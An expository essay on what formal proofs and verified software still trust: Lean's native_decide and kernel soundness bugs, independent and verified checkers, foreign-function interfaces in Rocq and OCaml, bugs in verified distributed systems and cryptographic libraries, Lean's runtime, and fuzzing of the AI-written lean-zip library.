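The proofs of some theorems depend on a calculation too long to do by hand, such as a search through billions of cases. A common method is to write a function, `check`, that examines some data d and returns true or false. The user proves that the theorem holds if `check d` is true, and then only has to run `check d`.

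Lean's kernel can evaluate a Boolean expression e by unfolding definitions, but this is slow. According to Lean's documentation, the `native_decide` tactic instead compiles e, runs it and, if the result is true, adds e = true as an axiom.

Suppose the definition of a function f gives the value b for an input a, but the compiled code returns a different value, c. Then anyone can prove anything:

1. The kernel unfolds the definition and confirms that f(a) = b.
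2. `native_decide` runs the code and adds an axiom that f(a) = c.
3. Therefore b = c.
4. The kernel can also prove b ≠ c, because they are different values.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, which proves `False`, a statement that no consistent logic can prove.
6. Every statement P follows from `False`. A proof by cases needs an argument for each way in which `False` could hold, and there are none.

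In cmlsharp's example, b was 6 and c was 0. The function doesn't have to be related to P, so an error in summing arrays can "prove" a falsehood about prime numbers. Whoever wants the contradiction also chooses the input, so it can be one that no sensible program would use. Honest proofs are at much less risk, because the wrong sum could affect one only if its own computations called `foldl` with an oversized stop index.

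### Which axioms a proof used

Lean's command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a theorem depends on. Lean's manual describes three of them, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, as standard and benign. Any other axiom in the list needs an explanation.

Lean's list of the axioms a proof uses did not always reveal native computation. Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, wrote a function that takes no input, reads a random byte and returns true if the byte is at least 128. In Lean's logic, such a function has one fixed value. Carneiro's proof evaluated it twice, and in about a quarter of attempts the first result was false and the second was true, which proved `False`. Lean listed no axioms for the proof. Carneiro suggested turning the operation that runs compiled code into an axiom so that it would appear in the list.

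By early 2026, proofs of this kind listed two extra axioms, `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`, but the names were the same whatever the proof had computed. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, considered the listing almost useless except for confirming that a proof used no native computation. Any file can add overrides, so users were trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler".

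*Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced a different mechanism in February 2026, and it appeared in Lean 4.29.0. Previously, one general axiom covered every result, and the kernel called the compiled code. Now the tactic runs the computation and adds a separate axiom for that result. The axiom's name includes the theorem's name, and users can click on it to jump to the tactic that added the axiom. The release notes (Lean, 2026) confirm that `Lean.trustCompiler` no longer appears in the list.

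A reader of the new list has to believe specific equations, such as "this checker returns true on this data", and can try to confirm each one by other means. Independent checkers can recheck the rest of the proof, assuming the equations. However, the list does not show which overrides ran during a computation.

### A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

The security company Trail of Bits found another usable mismatch, which it described in September 2026 in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The mismatch is in Lean's `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, which returns the part of a string between two byte positions. For a one-byte range at an astronomically large position, the definition returns the empty string because there is nothing there, but the compiled code returned the entire original string.

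The company used the string "a truly marvelous proof", a reference to Fermat's note in a margin. Lean's ordinary evaluator proved that the slice was empty, and `native_decide` proved that the same slice was the whole string. Fermat's Last Theorem followed from this contradiction. The theorem is true, but the same argument would also have proved its negation.

Trail of Bits found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review procedure. The function had a memory error as well as the mismatch. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the memory error about 90 minutes after the report, and the project merged it about three hours after the report. That fix did not remove the mismatch, which another contributor fixed five days after the report. The fault affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Lean (2026) lists both fixes in the release notes for version 4.34.0.

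For the false proof, `#print axioms` listed the three standard axioms and `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. The last name shows that the theorem `flt` relied on a native computation, but a correct computation would have produced the same kind of name. A reader can use the list to find the computation but has to check separately whether it was right.

### Keeping the compiled checker and its definition together

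Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, does not accept proofs that use `native_decide`. Some researchers use it anyway for calculations that would take the kernel too long. For example, *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses `native_decide` to check the large finite calculations behind the inequality.

*The Rank of 3 × 3 Matrix Multiplication over F₂ Is 23* (Tomar, 2026) is a much larger example. The usual way of multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices takes 27 multiplications of numbers, and Laderman found a method that takes 23 in 1976. Tomar proved that no method of the same kind can use only 22 when the arithmetic is modulo 2. The proof uses computer search to rule out every possible set of 22 multiplications. The searches produced about 13 terabytes of certificates, and checkers written in Lean verified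 them.

The first of Tomar's two formal proofs used compiled code for most of the checking because it was 100 to 1,000 times faster than the kernel. The proof called `native_decide` once for each batch of certificates and a few more times for other calculations, so its final theorem depends on 4,381,047 axioms besides the standard three.

While preparing this proof, Tomar found a way to derive `False` without any override or compiler bug. Lean finds a compiled checker by its name in a library file, but does not check that the file was compiled from the current definitions. If someone changes a definition and forgets to rebuild the library, the kernel uses the new definition while the processor runs code compiled from the old one. Tomar tried this with a toy checker and an outdated library, and Lean accepted the proof of `False`.

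To prevent this in the real proof, Tomar put each library in a directory named after a hash of its contents (a short code that changes if the contents do). Every batch recorded the hashes of the library and the compiled checkers it had used. The script that combined the batches rejected any whose hashes did not match the final build.

As a further test, Tomar picked 744 batches by a rule based on their names and reran 382 of them, mostly smaller ones, in Lean's interpreter. The interpreter doesn't use the compiled library or the C compiler, but it is 45 to 200 times slower. Every rerun reproduced the original result byte for byte. The reruns would probably have exposed a library that gave wrong results for many batches, but they could easily have missed one that gave wrong results for only a few. Lean's compiler also produces the code that the interpreter runs, so an error in that compiler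 could affect both the original runs and the reruns.

The second proof avoids these doubts by having the kernel evaluate every check, and its final theorem uses only the three standard axioms. One search in the first proof had about 740 billion steps, too many for the kernel, so Tomar found a different mathematical argument that needed searches a tenth of the size. The second proof took about 530,000 processor-hours, compared with 478,000 for the first. Tomar later deleted most of the certificates because of their size, so anyone who wants to recheck the whole proof independently has to regenerate them first.

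*Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (Hellwig, 2026) proves a 1996 conjecture about finite fields using 25 checkers that Lean evaluates outside the kernel, through the older mechanism with the two general axioms. After every change to the project, a script lists the checkers and verifies that none of the project's own definitions they use has its compiled code overridden by `implemented_by` or `extern`. AI generated the entire formalization, and Hellwig reviewed only the main statements, the definitions they use and the results taken as axioms, so the script can catch an override that no person has read.

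Hellwig's script would not have detected the faults in `foldl` or the string function, because those replacements are in Lean's own library. Hellwig includes the library's compiled code among the things a reader has to trust. Tomar's hashes would not reveal an override either, because a correctly built library also contains it. But Hellwig's checkers run in the interpreter, so their own code cannot come from an outdated library file. A project that relies on native computation could use both safeguards.

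### Bugs in the kernel

A theorem whose only listed axioms are the three standard ones does not rely on `native_decide`, but it does rely on the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the kernel is a computer program that implements Lean's logic. The logic is the model, and the official kernel, written in C++, is the executed code. The official kernel diverged from the logic several times in 2026.

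On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that any positive integer eventually reaches 1 if this step is repeated: halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1. Both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted the disproof.

In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), traced the error to nested inductive types. An inductive type is a data type defined by the ways of building its values. For example, a tree might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This type is nested because trees appear inside another type, the list. The kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type that it generates.

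The kernel checked only the types in the auxiliary type, not those in the original expression. Usually this made no difference, because everything in the original reappeared in the auxiliary type. But some types have a phantom parameter, which none of their fields mention. This parameter did not appear in the auxiliary type, so the kernel did not check an expression used as that parameter. The false proof used this gap to read a field from a value as though it belonged to a different type.

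Lean's normal interface would have rejected such an expression, so the attack needed a metaprogram (Lean code that builds definitions and proofs automatically) to send the declaration straight to the kernel. De Moura considered suggestions to restrict metaprograms misguided, because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled proof files directly, so the kernel must be able to reject bad declarations by itself.

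On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. De Moura's team posted a fix within an hour, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day. The release notes (Lean, 2026) warn that the bug could also fool `comparator`, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for checking possibly malicious proofs. A kernel bug fixed six days earlier was less serious because exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram to run in the same process as the kernel, and `comparator` was safe from it, according to the release notes for that fix (Lean, 2026).

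`#print axioms` did not reveal the July bug. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) proved 0 = 1, and Lean reported that the proof did not depend on any axioms. The command lists only the axioms a proof uses, and the kernel does not add an axiom when it wrongly accepts an expression.

### What a second checker adds

Nanoda checked the part of the declaration that the official kernel had skipped. But the version Kumar used did not verify the name of the type when an expression read a field from a value, and the false proof combined this bug with the kernel's. Another user had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before the report about Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

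In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who originally developed Isabelle, was sceptical about storing proofs so that other programs can recheck them. Lean has to store a proof as an object to allow this, which can take a lot of memory. Isabelle and HOL Light do not need to store proofs, because only their kernels' functions can create theorems. Paulson compared storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work either. He did not know of a single case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

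Evidence against this appeared within two days. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. De Moura reported that nanoda caught every mistake the search had found by 1 August. More bugs followed in August, and Lean's release notes for version 4.33.1 (2026) describe how other checkers fared.

| What went wrong in the official kernel | Result with nanoda |
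|---|---|
| Whether it judged two expressions equal could depend on which expressions it had compared earlier | Rejected both false proofs |
| It could fail to recognize a proposition, and so let a program extract data from a proof | Accepted the false proof |
| A 32-bit counter overflowed, and the kernel reused memory that was still in use | Not affected, because it does not use Lean's runtime |

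The second bug allowed a contradiction because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. If one proof that "some number exists" contains 0 and another contains 1, a program that could extract the numbers could be used to prove that 0 = 1. Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean, another checker, does not have this bug.

The third bug is a wraparound, like the one in the midpoint function. With enough references to one object, Lean's reference counter wrapped around, so Lean could free the object's memory too early. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove `False`. The bug could have existed even if the kernel's mathematical rules were correct.

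These results answer part of Paulson's objection. Nanoda caught most of the errors, though researchers had built the false proofs on purpose and nobody had relied on them. Independent checkers help most when they share little code or design. Lean4Lean had the nested-type bug because its code for inductive types is a translation of the official kernel's. A second checker also doesn't help with `native_decide`. It can recheck the rest of Tomar's first proof, but it has to assume the millions of computed results.

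### Verified checkers

A checker can itself be proved correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean so that people could prove theorems about its code. The checker could check all of Mathlib and ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Carneiro proved parts of it correct, but as of July 2026 the proof of consistency did not cover inductive types. De Moura expects that completing this part would have exposed the bug.

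By October, Lean came with con-leche, a checker with a complete consistency proof. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. `False` can't be true in any such model, so con-leche's algorithm can't accept a proof of it. Con-leche executes fewer instructions than the official kernel and can check Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

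The official Lean kernel checked the proof, which assumes that the set theory is consistent. A bug in that kernel could therefore have let through a faulty proof about con-leche. Like any Lean program, con-leche also relies on Lean's compiler and runtime. A proof about its algorithm could not have prevented the counter from overflowing.

To reduce the second risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, refines con-leche's algorithm. The two programs run on different compilers and runtimes, so a single bug is unlikely to affect both. The refinement proof still depends on Aeneas's translation from Rust to Lean.

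The command `lake check --paranoid` now checks a project with the official kernel and four others (nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron). It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption. This should make an attack like Kumar's much harder, because all of them would have to accept the same false proof.

Rechecking still takes effort, and many published proofs have not been rechecked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends testing AI-generated Lean code before trusting it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and by mid-November nobody had systematically run these tests on that code. Size is another obstacle. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines, and de Moura writes that the current method of exporting a whole project to external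 kernels does not scale to the largest projects. His team is working on checkers that can recheck only the changed parts.

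## Foreign functions and the unverified code around a proof

Proof kernels don't check the C or OCaml functions that a program calls, so rechecking a proof about the program in more kernels doesn't verify those functions. Programs need these foreign functions to read files, use a network or run special processor instructions, and often use them just for speed.

Suppose a Rocq programmer wants to call an OCaml function `f` that takes a natural number and returns a list of Booleans. The programmer writes two lines:

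```
Axiom f : nat -> list bool.
Extract Inlined Constant f => "f".
```

The axiom asserts that something named `f` exists with this type. The second line makes the extractor use the OCaml function of the same name. Without further assumptions about `f`, a proof about a program that calls it has to work for every Rocq function of that type.

To prove more, the programmer can add an axiom specifying what the foreign function returns. Monniaux and Boulmé show two ways this can go wrong.

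The specification may be impossible to satisfy. For example, a programmer might mean to declare an outside constant below 10 but type `n < 0` instead of `n < 10`. No natural number is below 0, so the axiom implies `False`, and therefore every other statement. A programmer can guard against this by finding a value in Rocq that meets the specification, such as 0 for `n < 10`.

Foreign code may also fail to meet a reasonable specification, as when OCaml supplied 11 for a constant that Rocq required to be below 10. Finding a suitable value in Rocq doesn't help, because the program uses the OCaml value.

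### A function that disagrees with itself

Declaring a foreign function can be unsafe even if nobody adds a specification. As with the function passed to `run`, hidden state can make an OCaml function return different results for the same argument, which no Rocq function can do. Monniaux and Boulmé's example is, in essence:

```
Axiom f : unit -> nat.
Definition z := (f tt =? f tt).
```

The type `unit` has only one value, `tt`, so both calls have the same argument. The operator `=?` tests whether two numbers are equal. It is easy to prove that z is true:

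1. Both sides of the test are the same expression, `f tt`.
2. For every natural number n, the test `n =? n` returns true.
3. Therefore z is true.

Monniaux and Boulmé link `f` to an OCaml function that adds 1 to a hidden counter and returns the new value. One call returns 1 and the other returns 2, so the compiled program computes false for z. The theorem is correct for every function that Rocq's logic allows, but this OCaml function isn't one of them.

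OCaml's test for whether two values are the same object in memory causes the same problem. Let x and y both be 1. In Rocq they are interchangeable, so comparing x with x must give the same answer as comparing x with y. In the extracted program, the first comparison returns true and the second returns false, because OCaml stores two copies of the number.

One remedy is to model a foreign call as an operation that may return any of several results. Two calls with the same argument may then return different results, so nobody can prove that z is true. CompCert-KVX, an extended version of CompCert, models OCaml's object comparison this way. Its only assumption about the comparison is that if it returns true, the two values are equal.

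But any function that uses such an operation has to be written in the same style, and so do its callers. Applying the method throughout CompCert would mean rewriting much of the compiler, so CompCert-KVX's developers use an unsafe shortcut to return to ordinary functions. Monniaux and Boulmé think the danger is small in a compiler. CompCert's register allocator has some global variables and might return different results if it ran twice on the same input, but it's hard to see why CompCert would run it twice and rely on the results being equal.

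### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

A server must constantly call outside code and rely on the results. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes that run across several computers. IronFleet and Verdi keep copies of the same state on several servers so the service survives if one crashes. Chapar is a data store designed for causal consistency, meaning that a client who can read an effect can also read its cause.

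The researchers read the code and documentation, guessed which assumptions might fail, and tested their guesses. They built a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and made system calls return errors, all of which a real operating system may do. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They also looked for bugs already known from unverified systems.

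They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in what they call the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the operating system. Two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools. Nine of the 11 shim bugs could make a server crash or hang. These four are typical:

| System | What the developers assumed | What can happen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdi | One read from the network returns a whole request | The read returns only part of it | The server crashes |
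| Verdi | If the server can't open its saved state, there is none | The operating system has too many files open | The server answers as if earlier operations had never happened |
| Chapar | The network delivers each update once | The network duplicates a packet | An old value overwrites a newer one |
| Verdi | The stack is large enough | One server falls more than 500,000 requests behind | Another server runs out of stack space and crashes |

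The stack overflow occurred in OCaml code that Rocq had extracted from a verified function. The function was correct, but its proof did not cover memory use. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as their model requires. They were right about the theorem, but they had connected the servers with UDP, which may lose or duplicate packets.

IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice. The server's code prevented this, but the program still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove that protection. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission in the specification and did not consider it a bug. In Chapar, an example client checked a condition that the program had just established, so the check could never fail.

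Two of the tool bugs together caused IronFleet's build tool to report that every program was correct, including one that asserted `False`. IronFleet came with a 64-bit prover and 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed. The build tool read only the first line of the verifier's output, which reported no errors, and missed the later line about the crash. It then built the executable.

In more than eight months, the researchers found no bugs in how the three verified systems implemented their protocols, although they looked specifically for them. A year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. The unverified systems are much larger and have many more users, so the totals aren't comparable. But protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to implement, and all four unverified systems had bugs in theirs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components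 of the three verified systems, had no shim bugs.

The shim layers, specifications and auxiliary tools typically had only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of each trusted computing base. Tests aimed at these parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs. But Fonseca and colleagues designed the tests after finding the bugs, so this doesn't show how many new ones the tests would find.

### The record of verified cryptography

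HACL\*, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux, has been in use longer than those prototypes. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified F\* code, from which their tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The compiler that translates F\* to C adds 1,800 lines of unverified C, called stubs.

Bhargavan, who has worked closely on the library, reports that in nine years the developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the stubs, even though the stubs amount to little more than 1% of the generated code. He doesn't say how many stub bugs there were, but gives the example of code that handles byte order on processors the project's automatic tests didn't cover.

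A small piece of unverified code also caused a serious failure in libcrux, a Rust library that Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, develops and partly verifies with hax. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), Filippo Valsorda reported in November 2025 that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same seed on two Arm computers, an Ampere server running Linux and a Mac.

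Some Arm processors have an instruction that takes the exclusive-or of two words, a and b, and rotates the result. For processors without it, libcrux had a replacement that performed the rotation with two shifts. According to the vulnerability database Miggo, one of the shifts used b instead of the exclusive-or.

With four-bit words, let a = 1100 and b = 0101. Their exclusive-or is 1001, and rotating it left by one place gives 0011. The correct method shifts 1001 left by one to get 0010, shifts it right by three to get 0001, and combines the two. The faulty method shifts b left instead, which gives 1010, so the combined result is 1011.

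The hash function SHA-3 uses this operation, and the algorithms ML-KEM and ML-DSA use SHA-3 to generate random-looking numbers. GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) reports that the bug caused wrong hashes, incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures. Bhargavan wrote that he had introduced it in code that never ran on the newer Arm machines he used for testing. Version 0.0.4 of the affected component fixed the bug.

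Another Arm bug came to light in May 2026. OSV's *Potentially Incorrect Output of Constant-Time Swap/Select on Aarch64* (2026) describes a routine that chose between two values based on whether an 8-bit number was zero. Its handwritten assembly compared the whole 32-bit register, although the other 24 bits could contain anything.

Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) lists thirteen defects in libcrux and hpke-rs, another Cryspen library. Nine were in unverified code. One involved nonces, numbers that a program must never use twice with the same encryption key. hpke-rs computed each nonce from a 32-bit message counter. OSV's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) explains that in release builds the counter silently returned to 0 after 2³² operations, so the nonces repeated. Repeated nonces can let an attacker decrypt or forge messages. The code checked for a maximum, but Symbolic Software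 points out that a 32-bit counter could never reach it.

In another case, a verified decryption function correctly reported an error when it received a damaged message. The unverified code around it responded to the error by panicking, so a single bad message could crash the program. The correct error handling was already in the file, but somebody had commented it out.

### Were there bugs in the verified code?

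The other four defects were in specifications and proofs. On 12 February 2026, a week after Symbolic Software's first findings, Bhargavan wrote of libcrux, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software, Kobeissi's company, replied the same day with three examples from ML-KEM. Cryspen also published a security advisory that day, reproduced by GCVE (2026), which listed fixes to its libraries and credited Kobeissi with first reporting two of the problems.

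The first example concerns decompression, which turns a d-bit number y back into a number below 3329. The ML-KEM standard defines the result as 3329y / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest integer. With whole-number division, this is

⌊(3329y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

Cryspen's formal specification had 1664 in place of 2ᵈ⁻¹. That constant is right for the compression function, which divides by 3329, and the author had apparently copied it. For d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 832 and the standard gives 0. The two agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs for d = 11, so Symbolic Software exaggerates when it claims that they disagree on every input for each d that ML-KEM uses.

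The second error was in the specification of encryption, which omitted a conversion and so added polynomials written in two incompatible forms. Both errors were in the specification, and the Rust code was correct. The third error was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in a single bit.

If code is correct but its specification is wrong, a full check of the proof that they match should fail. These errors survived because F\* never fully checked the relevant proofs. The project's build files made F\* accept some modules without proof and, by default, also those that were slow to check. Symbolic Software found no automatic job that turned the slow checks on. The project's status file still listed the modules as verified for correctness.

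Bhargavan's statement was about code, and none of the three examples shows verified Rust code producing a wrong result. Symbolic Software's objection is that users had reason to believe F\* had checked proofs it had skipped. Both points can be true, but if F\* skipped a module's proof, the module's good record is evidence of careful programming and testing, not of verification. Bhargavan had also written that the repository carefully documents what Cryspen has proved, but the documentation was wrong for these modules.

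The fourth error, which Symbolic Software (2026) added a week later, is harder to catch by running all the proofs. Libcrux's fast version of ML-DSA uses Intel's AVX2 instructions, which operate on several numbers at once. These instructions are foreign functions to F\*, so Cryspen described them with axioms. A wrong specification of multiplication made some of the axioms false. This is as dangerous as a false `assume!`, because F\* accepts whatever follows from an axiom.

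Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The projects differed in how they managed these failures, including how clearly they documented the limits of verification and whether they ran their proofs automatically after each change.

### Proving both sides of the boundary

Instead of assuming what a foreign function does, programmers can sometimes prove it. Korkut, Stark and Appel (2025), in *A Verified Foreign Function Interface between Coq and C*, present VeriFFI, which connects proofs about Rocq programs to proofs about the C functions they call. It works like this:

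1. The programmer declares the foreign functions in Rocq and writes a model of each one, an ordinary Rocq definition of what it should compute.
2. VeriFFI turns the model into a specification for the C function, with a precondition and a postcondition.
3. The programmer proves that the C code meets the specification, using the Verified Software Toolchain (VST), a system for proving C programs correct in Rocq.
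4. Proofs about the Rocq program can then use the model in place of the foreign function.

Their main example is addition of 63-bit integers. The model of adding a and b is (a + b) mod 2⁶³, so overflow is part of the definition. In memory, the compiled program represents a number n as 2n + 1. The extra 1 at the end lets the garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory, distinguish numbers from memory addresses. If x and y represent a and b, the C function returns x + y − 1, because

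(2a + 1) + (2b + 1) − 1 = 2(a + b) + 1.

The processor computes this sum modulo 2⁶⁴. Subtracting 2⁶⁴ from 2(a + b) + 1 is the same as subtracting 2⁶³ from a + b, so the result represents the value the model gives. Given this connection, a Rocq user can prove that addition is associative and rely on that proof when the C code runs.

The hidden counter would fail at the third step because its model would have to be a Rocq function, which returns one fixed number for `tt`, and nobody could prove that the C code returns that number on every call. Programs that need mutable data must describe their operations as a list of instructions. For arrays, a single C function creates a new array, carries out the instructions and returns the answer. The array changes during the run, but the answer depends only on the arguments.

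Korkut and colleagues had not yet proved the C function for arrays correct, and they left the specification and proof of the input/output function to future work. VeriFFI also relies on CertiCoq, the compiler from Rocq to C. CertiCoq's developers had proved its main parts correct but had not combined the proofs into one theorem, and nobody had yet stated the theorem for programs that call foreign functions. A VST proof shows that a C function gives the right result if it returns, but not that it will return.

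*Melocoton* (Guéneau, Hostert and colleagues, 2023) addresses programs written partly in OCaml and partly in C. Both languages can change data in memory, so the proofs on both sides must track it. A precondition and a postcondition specify each foreign function. The OCaml proof assumes that the function meets this specification, the C proof establishes that it does, and a theorem combines the two proofs.

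In the main example, an OCaml program uses a C library to find out whether compression would make some data smaller. One foreign function, `buf_alloc`, creates a buffer. The OCaml proof relies only on the function's precondition, that the requested capacity n is positive, and its postcondition, that it returns an empty buffer of capacity n.

The C proof is harder because OCaml's garbage collector may move or delete an object while C code still holds its address. The C code has to register the address first, and it mustn't modify values that OCaml treats as immutable, though nothing in C prevents it. Before Melocoton, only the OCaml manual described these rules, in English. Melocoton, by Guéneau and colleagues, gave the first formal definition of a large part of them.

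Their proofs cover simplified versions of OCaml and C, a simplified way of storing C data inside OCaml values, and a mathematical model of the garbage collector. Users must trust that these match the real languages and runtime, and that the compilers are correct. VeriFFI handles nearly all of C and includes a garbage collector that other researchers have proved correct, but its main language is Rocq, which few people use to write ordinary software.

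Both systems still need assumptions about the world outside the program. A programmer could use VeriFFI's approach to prove that a C function resends lost packets and discards duplicates, which would address the problem in Chapar. The proof would still need a specification of the operating system's network functions. If the programmer assumed that one read always returns a complete message, as Verdi's developers did, the proof could succeed and the server could still crash.

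## Runtime substitution: memory, numbers and data structures

Every Lean program depends on unverified C and C++, even if its author never calls a foreign function. Lean's compiler links each program to the runtime library. According to The Lean Language Reference, this library manages memory, schedules threads and provides fast versions of operations on numbers, strings and arrays.

### Numbers, strings and byte arrays

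On a 64-bit computer, compiled Lean programs represent a natural number in one of two ways. A number n below 2⁶³ is stored in one machine word as 2n + 1, so the word for 5 is 11. As in the programs that VeriFFI handles, the extra 1 marks the word as a number rather than a memory address. For a larger number, the word is the address of an object that holds an integer of any size, and an arithmetic library, usually GMP, does the calculations.

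Adding 1 to 2⁶³ − 1 therefore makes the runtime switch from one representation to the other. This addition is not a special case in the logic, so a proof about addition does not show that the runtime has a difficult case there. Lean's kernel also uses a big-number library, and The Lean Language Reference warns that an error in the kernel's arithmetic could undermine soundness.

The Lean Language Reference's *Strings* defines a string as a byte array together with a proof that the bytes are valid UTF-8, which encodes each character in one to four bytes. The string "L∃∀N" has four characters and eight bytes, because ∃ and ∀ take three bytes each.

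| | In the logic | In memory |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | An array of 8 bytes | The same 8 bytes, then a zero byte |
| Proof of valid UTF-8 | Part of the string | Absent |
| Number of bytes | Follows from the array | Stored as 8 |
| Number of characters | Follows from the bytes | Stored as 4 |
| Space allocated | No counterpart | Stored |

The runtime has to keep the stored numbers consistent with the bytes. Suppose a routine added a character to this string without updating the character count. A user could prove that the new string has five characters, but the compiled program would still report four.

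Earlier versions of Lean modelled a string as a list of characters. The developers chose the present model partly because it is closer to what the runtime does. The model still doesn't show how much work some operations take. For example, getting the byte array out of a string looks like reading a field, but the runtime copies every byte because it stores strings and byte arrays differently.

A byte array is further from its logical model than a string is. In the logic, it wraps an array of 8-bit integers, which wraps a list. The Lean Language Reference's *Byte Arrays* explains that in memory it is a packed block of bytes. The runtime keeps a short header in front of the data. Fixed-width integers also have runtime substitutes. For example, the 32-bit type runs as a native machine word, according to Lean's textbook for programmers.

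### Overwriting values that never change

Values in Lean's logic never change. If a is the byte array [1, 2, 3], setting its first byte to 9 produces a new array b = [9, 2, 3] and leaves a unchanged. To save time, the runtime overwrites the old array if its reference count is 1 and makes a copy otherwise.

Suppose the program sums the elements of both arrays. The correct total is 6 + 14 = 20. If the reference count were 1 while the program still needed a, the runtime would overwrite a and the total would be 28, although every theorem about the total would still give 20.

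A reference count that is too low can produce wrong results or free memory that the program still needs, as happened when the 32-bit counter wrapped around in Lean's kernel. Overcounting is less dangerous because the results are still right, although the runtime makes unnecessary copies and may never free the memory.

Even correct reference counts affect speed in ways that proofs don't capture. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), which describes writing a Zstandard decompressor in Lean, warns that a minor edit can leave a forgotten reference to a large array and ruin the program's performance. The edited program may still be the same function in the logic.

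### Arrays too large to exist

Lean's logic allows arrays that no computer could hold, and the runtime's developers often use the computer's limits to justify shortcuts. For example, if an array index is too large for the one-word representation, the runtime can treat it as out of bounds without checking the array. A comment in a Rust version of the runtime's interface on docs.rs outlines the reason. The index is at least 2⁶³ and each entry takes 8 bytes, so an array with that index would need more than 2⁶⁶ bytes, while 64-bit addresses can refer to only 2⁶⁴ bytes.

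This reasoning works only for arrays that already exist. A program can also request an array too large to exist. Before that request can fail, the runtime has to calculate how much memory to ask for. In April 2026, an experiment with a verified compression library exposed an error in that calculation.

### Fuzzing lean-zip

The library, lean-zip, came from an experiment by Kim Morrison at the organization that develops Lean. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude converted zlib, a widely used C compression library, to Lean with little human guidance. Claude first wrote a readable implementation that passed zlib's existing tests, then stated and proved properties of the code. In February, a faster version and a proof that it matches the first were still in progress.

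The main theorem is about a round trip. For every byte array smaller than 1 GiB and every compression level, compressing the array and then decompressing the result returns the original array:

size(data) < 2³⁰ → decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok(data).

De Moura attributes the size limit to the way Claude built the proof, which relied on "fuel", a step counter that guarantees a function terminates. The limit ensures the fuel doesn't run out. Slides from June (Lean, 2026) give a newer version in which the caller chooses a maximum output size and the theorem holds for any data that fits.

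The theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, not damaged or malicious files. It would also hold for a compressor that returned its input unchanged, so the tests inherited from zlib matter too.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an attempt to break the library by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. The blogger removed the theorems, the documentation and an optional connection to the C version of zlib, then gave the remaining code to a Claude agent. The agent did not know that the code was verified, since it might otherwise have given up too early.

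Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including ZIP extraction, gzip decompression and compression. It started them from 359 sample files. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known vulnerabilities in zlib, and used several tools that detect memory errors and undefined behaviour.

After 105,823,818 executions, the agent had found no memory errors in the code that Lean's compiler generated from lean-zip. It had found four crashing inputs, which revealed two faults: a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime and a crash in lean-zip's archive parser.

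The absence of memory errors is probably due to Lean itself, because ordinary Lean code needs either a proof or a run-time check before it reads an array element. Claude also credited Lean's type system when it assessed the code. The round-trip theorem can't explain the result, because most fuzzed files did not come from lean-zip's compressor. A decompressor with no theorems proved about it, written in another memory-safe language, might have done equally well in this test. The tools also did not check for wrong output, so the experiment is only weak evidence about the property that Claude had proved.

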